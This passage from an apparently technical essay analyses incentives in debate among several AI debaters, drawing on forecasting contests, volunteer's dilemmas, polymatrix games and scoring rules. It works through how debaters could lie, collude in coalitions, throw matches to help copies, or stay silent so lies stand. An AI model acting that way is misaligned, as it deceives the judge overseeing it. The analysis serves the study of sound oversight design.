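Forecasting contests with a single prize create the same incentive. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three forecasters predict a quantity that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three honestly report the average, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one reports slightly less than 0.5 while the others stay at 0.5, it wins nearly half the time. With only two forecasters, moving away from 0.5 would gain nothing.

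A single prize can distort forecasts even with only two contestants if they disagree about the odds. Suppose one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance and another reports 90%. If the first is honest, it wins only when the event doesn't happen, which it expects 20% of the time. If it reports 91%, it wins whenever the event happens, which it expects 80% of the time. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who want to beat a rival typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

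*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses contests with very many forecasters. A forecaster's expected reward is its chance of being right divided by the number of others who would be right with it. Each forecaster has some private evidence as well as the information they all share. Honest forecasts cluster around the shared expectation, so a forecaster that moves away from it loses little accuracy at first but would share the prize with fewer others if it won.

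For example, suppose everyone initially expects economic growth of 2%, and one forecaster has private evidence, as reliable as the shared evidence, that points to 4%. An honest forecast would be 3%, but in Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium the forecaster reports about 3.24%. If forecasters have no private evidence, their predictions spread out to match the shared probabilities, just as the proportion of honest debaters approaches q in a large debate.

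This exaggeration can be useful. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* shows that when the closest forecast wins, forecasters put more weight on what only they know, which makes their average forecast more accurate than the average of honest forecasts. A judge who picks one answer does not get this benefit. Witkowski and colleagues also note that better ways of combining forecasts outperform simple averages and can take advantage of honest reports.

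### A lottery that restores honest forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. A deterministic rule has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can report any probability, so some changes to a report make no difference. Their solution is to award the prize by lottery. For a single event, forecaster i wins with probability

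1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − average score of the others),

where Rᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 that rewards accurate probabilities. One such score is 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The chances always add up to 1. Since a forecaster cannot affect the others' scores, it does best by maximising its own, which it does by reporting what it believes.

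In the earlier example, the forecaster that believes the chance is 80% expects to win the lottery 50.5% of the time if it reports honestly and 49.9% of the time if it reports 91%. Exaggerating no longer improves its chance of winning, but a good report is now only slightly more likely to win than a bad one.

The lottery also often gives the prize to the wrong forecaster. With one event, even the best of n forecasters wins with probability at most 2/n. Witkowski and colleagues reduce this noise by holding a separate lottery for each of many independent events and giving the prize to whoever wins the most of them. The best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of events grows. *WOMAC* (2025) avoids lotteries by scoring each forecaster against the best combination of its peers' predictions, judged in hindsight. This makes the result less noisy, but the incentives are harder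 to analyse.

The organizers of a forecasting contest can eventually compare the reports with what happened, but in a debate the judge's verdict usually has to replace the outcome. A lottery of this kind would therefore reward debaters for predicting the judge. In the yes-or-no model, honesty would then be the best choice whenever q is above 1/2, because the lottery compares each debater with the others much as the pairwise rule does. The lottery would not help on questions where the judge is usually wrong.

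### Why refuting a lie becomes a shared benefit

In a two-player debate, a debater that exposes its opponent's lie gets the whole benefit. With several debaters, everyone except the liar gains, including those that stayed silent. The debater that speaks may also hurt its own chances, because it uses up a statement that could have supported its own answer and may confuse the judge.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this kind of situation. Each player decides whether to volunteer for a burdensome task without knowing what the others will do. If at least one volunteers, everyone gets the benefit, but only the volunteers bear the burden. Each player would rather volunteer than see the task left undone, but would prefer that somebody else did it.

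Suppose that m debaters could refute a lie. The benefit to each of them is 1, and the cost of speaking is c. In the symmetric equilibrium, each stays silent with probability s. Speaking gives 1 − c for certain, while staying silent gives 1 unless all the others are silent too, so its expected value is 1 − sᵐ⁻¹. A debater is indifferent when

sᵐ⁻¹ = c,

and the chance that nobody refutes the lie is sᵐ.

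If speaking reduces a critic's payoff by a quarter of the benefit, a lone critic always speaks, because it nets 3/4 of the benefit instead of nothing. With two critics, each is silent a quarter of the time, so the lie goes unchallenged 1/4 × 1/4 = 6.25% of the time. With three, each is silent half the time, and the lie goes unchallenged 12.5% of the time. This chance approaches 25% as the number of critics grows. Each critic's expected payoff stays at 3/4 of the benefit, so a critic gains nothing from having others who could speak.

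A fixed prize makes the problem much worse because debaters who give the same answer have to share it. If m honest debaters give the same answer and a refutation makes the judge more likely to choose it, each gets only 1/m of the gain. The last column shows the results when the benefit is divided by m and the cost stays at a quarter.

| Possible critics | Lie stands if each gets the full benefit | Lie stands if they divide one benefit |
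|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 65% |
| 4 | 15.7% | 100% |

With four critics, each one's share of the benefit is no larger than the cost, so a debater gains nothing by criticizing, even if it expects everyone else to stay silent. Adding honest debaters may therefore not raise q, because they improve the judge's accuracy only if they make the relevant arguments.

Experiments with people support only part of the theory. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), people usually volunteer less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups typically don't fail more often. The same paper shows that if effort succeeds only some of the time, a larger group may be either more or less likely to succeed than a smaller one. Explaining a difficult refutation fits this condition better than Diekmann's original task does, because a second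 attempt may work where the first did not.

The dilemma also has equilibria in which one player always volunteers and the rest never do. Debaters could settle on one of these if something distinguished them from each other, such as a fixed speaking order. Identical copies of a model that respond to the same situation in the same way would find it harder to agree on who volunteers.

The simplest remedy is to assign one debater to criticise each answer and reward it separately for doing so, which restores the case with a single possible critic. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique provides most of the benefit, so this would probably lose little if the critic is good at finding errors. A designer could instead give a bonus to whoever refutes the lie, taken from the liar's reward so that the total stays fixed. This would also encourage debaters to attack true answers, so the judge would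 have to recognise a sound refutation.

*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* suggests making failure more damaging for everyone. In the example with two critics who each get the full benefit, doubling the benefit while leaving the cost unchanged reduces the chance that the lie stands from 6.25% to about 1.6%. But this wouldn't work if the cost of criticising were a lower chance of winning the same prize, because doubling the prize would then double the cost too.

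### Equilibria that carry no information

The debate can also settle into an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing. For example, all n debaters might always answer "yes", whatever the truth is. When the correct answer is "no", they are all lying, so this equilibrium is stable only if the judge backs a lone truth-teller at most 1/n of the time.

The single-prize rule is good at breaking up this kind of conformity because it offers a lone dissenter the whole prize. But it offers that prize whether or not the dissenter is honest, so it is bad at preserving unanimous honesty. To remove false agreement while keeping true agreement, a judge must back lone truth-tellers more than 1/n of the time and lone liars less than 1/n of the time. The judge therefore cannot always favour the majority or always favour the lone dissenter.

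Punishing disagreement would remove the reward for dissent but make copying more attractive. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, point out that two agents penalised for acting differently may choose the same fixed action. They design a reward that avoids this for two agents with opposing biases. The size of the disagreement reveals the biases, and the reward corrects for them. In the only equilibrium, both actions are then as close to the ideal as the designer likes. However, the designer must know exactly how one agent's bias depends on the other's.

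Bergemann and colleagues also examine peer scoring, which rewards an agent's report by how well it predicts another agent's report. In their example, two agents each receive a private signal, high or low. Both signals are high if the true answer is 1, and exactly one is high if it is 0. An agent with a high signal expects a score of 5/9 for reporting it honestly and 1/3 for lying. An agent with a low signal expects 1 for honesty and 7/9 for lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium even though nobody checks the answer.

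The scores also allow an uninformative equilibrium. Suppose one agent always reports "low" and the other always reports "high". The first gets 1 and would get 7/9 by switching, while the second gets 1/9 and would get −1. Neither gains by changing its report, whatever its signal, and the designer learns nothing from their fixed reports. Their average score is 5/9, compared with 2/3 under honesty, which gives them a shared reason to prefer the honest equilibrium but doesn't ensure that they reach it. The total reward also varies, so the scheme is no longer zero-sum.

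Silence can also be an equilibrium. In the earlier example, if four or more debaters must share the benefit of a refutation, none of them gains by being the only one to criticise. A judge who treats the absence of objections as evidence that an answer is correct would then accept lies that every debater could have refuted. Assigning a critic that doesn't share its reward removes this equilibrium, as long as the reward is greater than what the critic loses by speaking.

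Finally, the judge may ignore the debate. Debaters who expect this have no reason to say anything useful, and if they don't, the judge loses nothing by ignoring them. A judge who picks at random has an accuracy of 1/2 in the yes-or-no model. With three debaters, each then tells the truth half the time in the symmetric equilibrium.

This equilibrium requires a judge that adapts to the debaters, such as a model trained alongside them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* rules out the equilibrium by treating the judge as a fixed part of the design instead of a player. In practice, even a fixed judge may not examine the arguments. In the two pairings of models where debate did not help, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge's rate of verifying answers fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken.

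A designer can prevent the judge from ignoring the debate by requiring it to check the disputed claims in a random sample of debates. Suppose that a check always reveals the truth and that the judge picks at random in the rest. If a fraction f of debates are checked, the judge's accuracy is (1 + f)/2. With two debaters, any positive fraction makes honesty dominant. With n debaters under the single-prize rule, unanimous honesty requires

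f ≥ 1 − 2/n,

which is a third of debates with three debaters, half with four and 80% with ten. The debaters must also be unable to tell in advance which debates the judge will check.

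## Rewards summed over pairwise contests

The pairwise rule adds up each debater's results against the others, so honest debaters no longer have to share a prize. This preserves some of the two-player guarantees, and nearly all of them if debaters can argue separately against each opponent. Ranking the debaters by their totals removes these guarantees again.

### A fresh pair of agents at every step

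*AI safety via debate* suggests a version with many agents. At each step, a new Alice and a new Bob make one statement each. The judge reads all the statements and picks a winner for each pair, and within a pair one agent's gain is the other's loss. The seventh Alice has no reason to defend the second Alice's lie or mistake, because her reward depends only on her own contest, whereas a debater in an ordinary debate has to keep defending anything false it said early on.

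The version with many agents can reproduce any two-player debate if every Alice receives the same score. Irving and colleagues know of no natural way to do the reverse, so this version may be more powerful. But a shared score also brings back the motive to protect earlier lies, which fresh agents were meant to remove. For example, the seventh Alice now loses if the judge discovers the second Alice's lie.

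Irving and colleagues worried that a judge may find it much harder to assess a statement in the middle of a debate than the debate as a whole, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes. They also noted that games with more than two players are harder to solve in general, and that the most impressive training results at the time came from two-player zero-sum games.

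Another difficulty is that the judge sees every statement, so something the second Bob says may decide the contest between the seventh Alice and the seventh Bob. The second Bob could then be a kingmaker in a contest that doesn't affect his own reward. Splitting rewards into transfers between pairs of players prevents this only if each contest depends on nobody but its two contestants. In Odd One Out, for example, each player could start with 1/3, and the lone dissenter could take 1/3 from each of the others. Every transfer is between two players, but whether Alice gives 1/3 to Bob still depends on what Carol picks.

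### Zero-sum polymatrix games

Games that meet this condition are called polymatrix games. Each player is a point on a network, and each link is a two-player game. A player chooses one strategy, uses it against all its neighbours, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Apart from a constant, the yes-or-no model with the pairwise rule is such a game, with a link between every pair of debaters.

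A polymatrix game can have a fixed total even if the contests on its links do not. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which evaders each choose an exit and inspectors each watch one exit in their own area. An inspector wins 1 for each evader caught at the watched exit, and every evader who gets through wins 1. The total always equals the number of evaders, but the combined payoff on the link between one evader and one inspector depends on whether the evader enters that inspector's area. Cai and colleagues prove that any zero-sum polymatrix game can be rewritten so that every link has a fixed total, without changing any player's payoff. They also give an efficient test for whether a polymatrix game has a fixed total, so a designer need not check every combination of strategies.

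Linear programming can find an equilibrium of these games, as it can with two players. Let y be a list of the probabilities with which each player chooses its strategies, and let pᵢ(s, y₋ᵢ) be player i's expected payoff from strategy s when the others follow y. The program assigns each player a number wᵢ and minimises

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, subject to wᵢ ≥ pᵢ(s, y₋ᵢ) for every player i and strategy s.

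The constraint means that wᵢ is at least the best payoff player i could get while the others follow y, which is at least the payoff it gets by following y itself. The payoffs from following y add up to zero, so the sum of the w's cannot be negative. The sum is zero only if no player could do better by switching, which makes y a Nash equilibrium. Since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, the minimum is always zero, and every solution of the program is an equilibrium. Cai and colleagues also prove this without assuming that an equilibrium exists.

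The program is linear because each term of pᵢ involves only one opponent's probabilities. This method doesn't work in other three-player games, where terms can multiply both opponents' probabilities together.

The same property means that a player's payoff from a fixed action depends only on how often each opponent makes each choice, not on whether the opponents' choices are correlated. If player i gets wᵢ in a coarse correlated equilibrium, then no fixed action can give it more than wᵢ when its opponents independently follow their average strategies from that equilibrium. The w's also add up to zero, so they solve the linear program, and the average strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In Odd One Out, by contrast, the average strategies from a correlated equilibrium did not. This difference matters for training because no-regret learners reach coarse correlated equilibria on average.

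Shared randomness doesn't help a coalition in a polymatrix game either. Opponents who randomise separately can force a player's payoff down to its security level, and opponents who share a coin can't force it any lower. In the coin game, by contrast, sharing a coin doubled what Alice and Bob could be sure of winning.

### Where polymatrix games still differ from two-player games

Cai and colleagues use two small games to show which two-player properties fail. In one, Alice always picks heads, while Bob and Carol each choose a side. Alice wins 1 from Bob if he matches her and pays him 1 if he doesn't. Bob wins 1 from Carol if they match and pays her 1 if they don't.

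Suppose Carol picks heads. Bob then wins one contest and loses the other whatever he does, so he breaks even. If he picks tails, the payoffs to Alice, Bob and Carol are −1, 0 and 1. If he tosses a fair coin, everyone's expected payoff is zero. Both are equilibria, so equilibrium payoffs are not unique. Bob is a kingmaker, because his choice changes the others' payoffs but not his own, even though every contest is zero-sum.

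Carol's safest strategy is to flip a fair coin, which guarantees her zero. But she never does this in equilibrium, because Bob would respond by always picking tails to beat Alice, and Carol would then do better with heads. The players' security levels are −1, 0 and 0. Since payoffs sum to zero, this leaves 1 to divide, and Bob's choice determines how Alice and Carol split it.

In the other game, all three players choose heads or tails. Alice beats Bob if they match, Bob beats Carol if they match, and Carol beats Alice if they match. Everyone picking heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone picking tails, because any player who switched would turn one win into a loss and one loss into a win. But if Alice plays tails from one equilibrium while Bob and Carol play heads from the other, Carol loses both of her contests and could win both by switching to tails. The equilibria are therefore not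 interchangeable, even though each player can guarantee an expected payoff of zero by flipping a fair coin and gets zero in every equilibrium.

These problems arise because a strategy that works well against one opponent may work badly against another.

### Why honesty is dominant in the yes-or-no model

In the yes-or-no model, the same answer is best against every opponent. Suppose that h of a debater's rivals are honest and k of them lie. Its expected reward under the pairwise rule is

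- for honesty: h/2 + kq
- for lying: h(1 − q) + k/2.

The difference is (h + k)(q − 1/2), or (n − 1)(q − 1/2), whatever the mix of rivals. Honesty is therefore strictly dominant for any number of debaters when q is above 1/2. With three debaters and a judge who is right 60% of the time, the rewards are as follows.

| Honest rivals | Reward for honesty | Reward for lying | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
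| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The final answer is therefore always correct, whereas under the single-prize rule it is correct 60% to 80% of the time. A judge as accurate as the people in Carro and colleagues' study can support any number of honest debaters instead of just two.

The pairwise rule can do no better than a two-player debate. If q is below 1/2, every debater lies, and the judge gets no warning because they all agree. Honest debaters also can't help one another, because each contest has only one debater on each side.

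This can make the single-prize rule the better choice. Suppose a lone honest debater fails to convince the judge 55% of the time. Under the pairwise rule, q is 45% and lying is dominant. If three debaters instead compete in one joint debate for a single prize, and two honest debaters fail independently, the judge sides with a lone liar only when both fail, which happens 30.25% of the time. This is less than the 1/3 chance of winning that the liar would have if it were honest. Honesty also does better when only one rival is honest (about 0.349 against 0.275) and when neither is (0.45 against 0.333), so it is dominant. The result depends on the two honest debaters failing independently, which is unlikely if they are copies of one model.

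### Unilaterally competitive games

*Unilaterally competitive games* (Kats and Thisse, 1992) defines a class of games that keeps even more of the two-player properties. In these games, whenever a player gains by changing its strategy, every other player loses, and whenever the change leaves that player's payoff the same, it leaves everyone else's the same too. The second requirement rules out kingmaking by definition. The total payoff doesn't have to be fixed.

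*Optimal Strategies in n-Person Unilaterally Competitive Games* (De Wolf, 1999) gives an example that meets a slightly weaker version of the condition. Three sellers of the same product each charge 89, 95 or 99, and buyers choose the cheapest, splitting evenly if there is a tie. In equilibrium, all three charge 89 and earn about 29.7 each. A seller who charges 89 earns at least that much whatever the other two do, even if they coordinate.

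De Wolf proves that this kind of guarantee holds in every unilaterally competitive game that has an equilibrium. Each player's equilibrium payoff equals its security level, and the equilibria are exactly the combinations of strategies that guarantee those levels. Every equilibrium therefore gives the same payoffs, and the equilibria are interchangeable, as Kats and Thisse had already shown. Iimura (2017), in *Unilaterally competitive games with more than two players*, adds that such a game with three or more players always has an equilibrium in which no player randomises. From any starting point, the players can reach such an equilibrium through some sequence of improvements made by one player at a time.

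The yes-or-no model with the pairwise rule belongs to this class when q is above 1/2. A debater that switches from lying to honesty gains (n − 1)(q − 1/2), and each rival loses q − 1/2, whether or not that rival is honest. With the single-prize rule, the model is outside the class, because a debater's switch can lower both its own reward and a rival's. For example, let q be 60%, with Alice and Bob honest and Carol lying. If Alice switches to the lie, her reward falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and Carol's falls from 0.4 to 0.2, while Bob's rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

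Few games meet the condition once players can randomise. In one of De Wolf's three-player examples, it holds for fixed strategies but not for random ones. If the second player tosses a coin and the third plays a particular strategy, the first player expects 4.5 from either of its options, but the second player expects 3.5 under one and 5.5 under the other. De Wolf also reports that if all but one of three or more players have exactly two options, at least one player must have a dominated option. A designer is therefore unlikely to find such a game unless some answers are plainly inferior, as in the yes-or-no model.

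### Debates with several rounds

A debate is usually a sequence of moves rather than one simultaneous choice. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) extends the polymatrix results to Markov games, in which the players' actions affect both their immediate rewards and the situation they face next. In a debate, that situation would be the transcript so far.

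In their version, rewards must be pairwise, and the probability of each next situation must be a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action. Roughly, chance may select one player whose action determines what happens next, but the outcome may not depend on how several players' actions combine. Only players linked to everyone else can have this influence. If these conditions hold and the rewards add up to zero, taking each player's average strategy in each situation of a coarse correlated equilibrium again gives a Nash equilibrium.

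A debate satisfies the condition on what happens next if the debaters take turns, but not if three debaters speak at once and then respond to everything they have heard, because the next transcript then depends on all three statements together. Park and colleagues also found that in games without a fixed end, computing an equilibrium whose strategies don't change over time is PPAD-hard unless the network is a star, with one central player linked to all the others. They give workable methods for computing equilibria whose strategies can change over time.

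A designer can avoid these conditions by holding a separate debate for each pair. Each debate is then an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, however many rounds it has.

### Separate debates protect an outsider from coalitions

Separate debates also let a debater adapt to each opponent. In the game where Alice always picks heads, Bob could guarantee a reward of 1 if he could pick tails against her and toss a coin against Carol. But he has to use the same pick against both, so he can guarantee only 0.

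Suppose Alice and Bob form a coalition against Carol, and each pair debates separately. Carol can play her best strategy in each debate, which guarantees her an expected reward of at least that debate's value to her, whatever her opponent does. Expected rewards add up even when Alice and Bob coordinate, so the coalition cannot push Carol's total expected reward below the sum of the two values. Carol only needs to make fresh random choices in each debate, so that Alice can't tell Bob what to expect.

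Added over all the debaters, these values equal the total reward, so every debater's equilibrium payoff is its security level. The equilibria are also interchangeable, because a set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each pair's strategies form an equilibrium of that pair's debate. In the yes-or-no model with three debaters and q above 1/2, an honest Carol can count on at least 1 of the total reward of 3, even if Alice and Bob agree on a lie.

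But letting debaters change their answers from one opponent to the next can encourage them to lie selectively. Suppose all three debaters are honest, and Alice could win with a lie 60% of the time against Bob but only 30% against Carol. If she must give both the same answer, her expected reward is 1 for honesty and 0.9 for lying. If she can answer each separately, she can lie to Bob and be honest with Carol, which raises her expected reward to 1.1. A designer could require each debater to give one answer but allow separate arguments for it. This would deter Alice from lying, and it would still protect Carol as long as the true answer is her best choice against both opponents.

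Separate debates also take more of the judge's time, since ten debaters make 45 pairs. The designer could instead give each debater one random opponent, which takes only five debates and preserves the incentives, but makes each debater's reward noisier.

### Thrown matches

Adding up the results also removes the profit from losing on purpose. If Alice deliberately loses to Bob in a separate debate, he gains exactly what she gives up, so taking turns doing this over many debates would never raise their combined reward. Alice might still throw a debate to help a copy of herself, but if she must give all opponents the same answer, she loses more than the copy gains. With three honest debaters, Alice would lose 2(q − 1/2) by lying, while Bob would gain only half of that and Carol would get the rest.

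Debaters can gain by throwing a debate if the designer ranks them by their totals. Suppose three evenly matched debaters meet in pairs, and whoever wins the most debates gets a prize of 1, split evenly if there is a tie. If everyone plays to win, each has an expected prize of 1/3. Now suppose Carol finishes her two debates first, and Alice and Bob agree that if exactly one of them has beaten her, the other will throw the last debate.

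- A quarter of the time, Carol wins both debates and takes the prize.
- Half the time, she wins one and loses one. Without the deal, she would have an even chance of a three-way tie. With it, she gets nothing.
- A quarter of the time, she loses both, and Alice and Bob compete normally.

The deal lowers Carol's expected prize from 1/3 to 1/4. It raises Alice's and Bob's to 3/8 each, calculated before they know which of them will have to lose.

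Ranking debaters by their total rewards can also restore the incentive to lie alone. If the debater with the highest total takes the whole prize, and the judge makes the same mistake in every contest on a given question, a lone liar beats all its rivals with probability 1 − q, so honesty again requires q to be at least 1 − 1/n. If the judge's mistakes were independent, a lone liar facing two honest rivals with q at 60% would win both contests only 16% of the time. When the designer just adds up the rewards, the expected total is the same whether or not the mistakes coincide.

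*AI safety via debate* discusses a related problem within a single debate. If only winning counts, a losing debater has a reason to take risks. The debater might search for a subtle argument that could prove important, but might also try to mislead the judge. The paper suggests that the judge could instead give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score, so that neither has a reason to make a risky move that lowers their expected score. A prize for the highest total across debates would give debaters a reason to take such risks again.

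According to its *Scores FAQ*, the forecasting website Metaculus gives each forecaster a Peer score, which is the average difference between their score and everyone else's on a question. The Peer scores on a question add up to zero. Metaculus divides a tournament's prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total, and forecasters with a negative total get nothing. Metaculus calls this rule "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions, meaning that forecasters should report what they believe. It also considered using the exponential of the total, which would eventually give all the money to one person.

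If the money is divided in proportion to the square of each debater's points from pairwise contests, two debaters can profit by throwing matches. Suppose three debaters have 10 points each, so Alice and Bob together get two thirds of the money. If Alice gives Bob 5 points by losing on purpose, their squares add up to 250 out of 350, and their combined share rises to 71%.

### Relative scoring

The pairwise rule resembles a method economists developed for forecasters. Proper scoring rules, such as the quadratic score (1 minus the squared error), reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), Kilgour and Gerchak made such rules competitive by giving each forecaster their own score minus the average of the others' scores.

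The payment to forecaster i can be written as

Sᵢ − (average of the others' scores) = (1/(n − 1)) × the sum of (Sᵢ − Sⱼ) over all the other forecasters j.

Each term is a two-player zero-sum contest between forecasters i and j, so the scheme is a zero-sum polymatrix game. Honest reporting is still each forecaster's best strategy, because a forecaster can't change the others' scores.

Relative scoring can also discourage forecasters from influencing decisions. Suppose a decision maker asks what would happen under each of several policies and then chooses one. A single forecaster rewarded for accuracy might steer the decision towards a policy whose effects are easy to predict. Two forecasters with the same information who are scored against each other gain nothing from this, because an easier question raises both their scores equally. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that a zero-sum competition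 for accuracy removes the incentive to influence the decision maker's choice, and that only zero-sum competition can do so. In a toy experiment, AI models trained this way did not learn to influence decisions even when the environment rewarded it. When a model already influenced decisions, zero-sum training removed the behaviour faster and more thoroughly than taking away the reward for it.

Wagering mechanisms extend relative scoring by letting each forecaster choose how much to stake. In a version by Lambert and co-authors, a forecaster receives its stake multiplied by the difference between its score and the stake-weighted average of all scores. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, no forecaster can lose more than its stake.

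### How forecasters can collude

Relative scoring gives each forecaster a reason to be honest, but it doesn't give every group one. Suppose Alice thinks an event has a 40% chance and Bob thinks 60%, while Carol reports some other probability. If Alice and Bob are honest, their quadratic scores are 0.64 and 0.84 if the event happens, and the reverse if it doesn't, so their average is 0.74 either way. If both report 50%, each scores 0.75 whatever happens, so together they do better against Carol.

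With three forecasters, the combined payment to Alice and Bob is the average of their two scores minus Carol's score. If Alice and Bob both report 50%, together they gain 0.01 and Carol loses 0.01, whether or not the event happens. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) proves that relative scoring and the wagering version both have this weakness. Any group of two or more forecasters who disagree can make a guaranteed profit, unless the group includes everyone. Under the quadratic rule, the profit grows with the square of the disagreement. If Alice believed 20% and Bob 80%, the profit would be nine times as large.

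The protection that separate contests give an outsider depends on everyone agreeing on the odds, so this doesn't contradict it. When two forecasters disagree, the average of their forecasts scores better than the average of their separate scores, so Carol effectively faces better opponents.

Alice and Bob must also be able to pay each other. By their own estimates, each expects to lose 0.025 by joining the scheme. But if Alice pays Bob 0.15 when the event happens, and he pays her 0.15 when it doesn't, each gains 0.005 either way. Debaters that can't share their rewards would find this harder to arrange. Chun and Shachter point out that an intermediary, such as a website that collects forecasts, could make the profit without the forecasters knowing.

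When Alice and Bob both report 50%, the designer cannot see that they disagree or learn which of them forecasts better.

### Attempts to prevent collusion

With two forecasters, paying each one their own score minus the other's prevents them from profiting by colluding, because their combined payment is always zero. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, explain that this doesn't extend to larger groups, because fixing the whole group's total payment doesn't stop a smaller coalition within it from profiting.

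*Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) presents a rule that stops colluding forecasters from guaranteeing themselves a profit, as long as nobody reports a probability too close to 0 or 1. But the rule can require enormous payments, up to about 10 trillion units with five forecasters whose reports must lie between 10% and 90%. Scaling the payments down would, in many ordinary cases, leave forecasters with almost nothing to gain from accuracy.

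Freeman and colleagues also considered giving up some precision. For example, the designer could pay a forecaster 1 if its report gave the true outcome more than a 50% chance, and nothing otherwise. This prevents guaranteed profits from collusion, but gives a forecaster who believes 80% no reason to report 80% rather than 60%. Combining this kind of rule with a payment based on the median report makes honesty the only strategy that no other strategy dominates, though a forecaster may sometimes lose nothing by misreporting.

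Neyman and Roughgarden found the first rule that always gives forecasters a strict reason to be honest and never allows a coalition a certain profit. With n forecasters, each receives

its own quadratic score − (n − 1)² × the quadratic score of the others' average report + α × the others' average probability for the outcome that occurred,

where the designer sets α to a negative number or a large enough positive one. The first two terms make a coalition's combined payment depend only on the average of its members' reports. The last term ensures that changing this average lowers the combined payment in at least one outcome. With more than two forecasters, the total payment is no longer fixed, so this protection comes at the expense of the zero-sum property.

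The rule prevents only guaranteed profits. Members of a coalition may still all gain on average, and Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether any rule could prevent that. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, proposes dividing forecasters into random pairs and paying each the difference between its score and its partner's. Two colluders can then raise their combined payment only if they land in different pairs. With four forecasters, Alice and Bob land in different pairs two thirds of the time, and then gain 0.02 between them by both reporting 50%. They lose nothing when they land in the same pair. Averaged over the possible pairings, the payments are the same as under ordinary relative scoring, so random pairing doesn't remove the expected gain from colluding.

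### When a verdict replaces the outcome

In a debate, these scoring rules have the same weakness as the forecasting lottery because they reward debaters for predicting the judge. A debater who knows the answer is "yes" but expects the judge to say so only 60% of the time does best by reporting 60%. If it expects the judge to say "yes" only 30% of the time, it does best by reporting 30%, which points to the wrong answer.

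Debaters, unlike weather forecasters, can also influence the outcome they are forecasting. Under relative quadratic scoring, a debater whose forecast is above the average of the others' forecasts gets a larger reward if the verdict is "yes" than if it is "no". That debater therefore has a reason to argue for "yes" whatever the truth is, and debaters below the average have a reason to argue for "no".

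## Several interested experts before one judge

A debater that benefits from a particular verdict is in much the same position as a lobbyist or trial lawyer. Economists have long studied how much a decision-maker can learn from several such experts. Their answers depend on whether the experts can only withhold evidence, can choose which evidence to produce, or can say anything without penalty. Most of these experts each want a fixed verdict whatever the truth is, whereas debaters in the yes-or-no model choose which answer to defend.

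### Experts who can withhold evidence but not forge it

Suppose a company knows its product's score on a safety test, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. It can publish the score or stay silent but cannot falsify it, and it wants the judge's estimate to be as high as possible. If the judge estimated a silent company's score at 3, the average, companies with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Only companies with a 1, 2 or 3 would then stay silent, and their average is 2, so a company with a 3 would publish too. A company with a 2 would publish for the same reason, so the judge could conclude that a silent company has a 1 and would learn the score in every case from a single self-interested expert.

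This works only if the judge is sceptical enough. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) shows that a judge should be more sceptical of an incomplete disclosure the more evidence it expects the expert to have. A judge overseeing a more capable AI system may not know what evidence exists, and so cannot tell which omissions are suspicious.

Experts with opposed interests can make up for a judge's naivety. Suppose the judge always reads silence as a 3, so the company can raise the judge's estimate by hiding a 1 or a 2. Now add a rival that also knows the score and wants the estimate to be low. The company publishes a 4 or a 5, the rival publishes a 1 or a 2, and if the score is 3, the judge's guess is already right. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary when the judge is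 sophisticated and well informed. When the judge isn't, competition is generally not enough, but it can replace sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

The experts do not all have to oppose one another. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises Milgrom and Roberts's condition that, whatever the truth is, some expert wants it known. Full revelation is then the only equilibrium, because if the truth were hidden, that expert would publish the proof. A third expert therefore helps only by exposing something the first two would both rather hide. If ten companies all wanted a high estimate, the naive judge would be as wrong about a 1 or a 2 as with one company.

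Experts must also be able to publish without burden or limit. If speaking burdens the speaker, the volunteer's dilemma returns, and if the turns run out, the judge can reach the wrong answer, as in Kovařík and Carey's feature debate.

### Experts who choose which evidence to produce

Experts can also influence a judge by deciding what to investigate. In models of Bayesian persuasion, an expert publicly chooses a test before anyone knows the result. The judge always sees the result and updates by the rules of probability, but the expert can design the test to suit its own interests.

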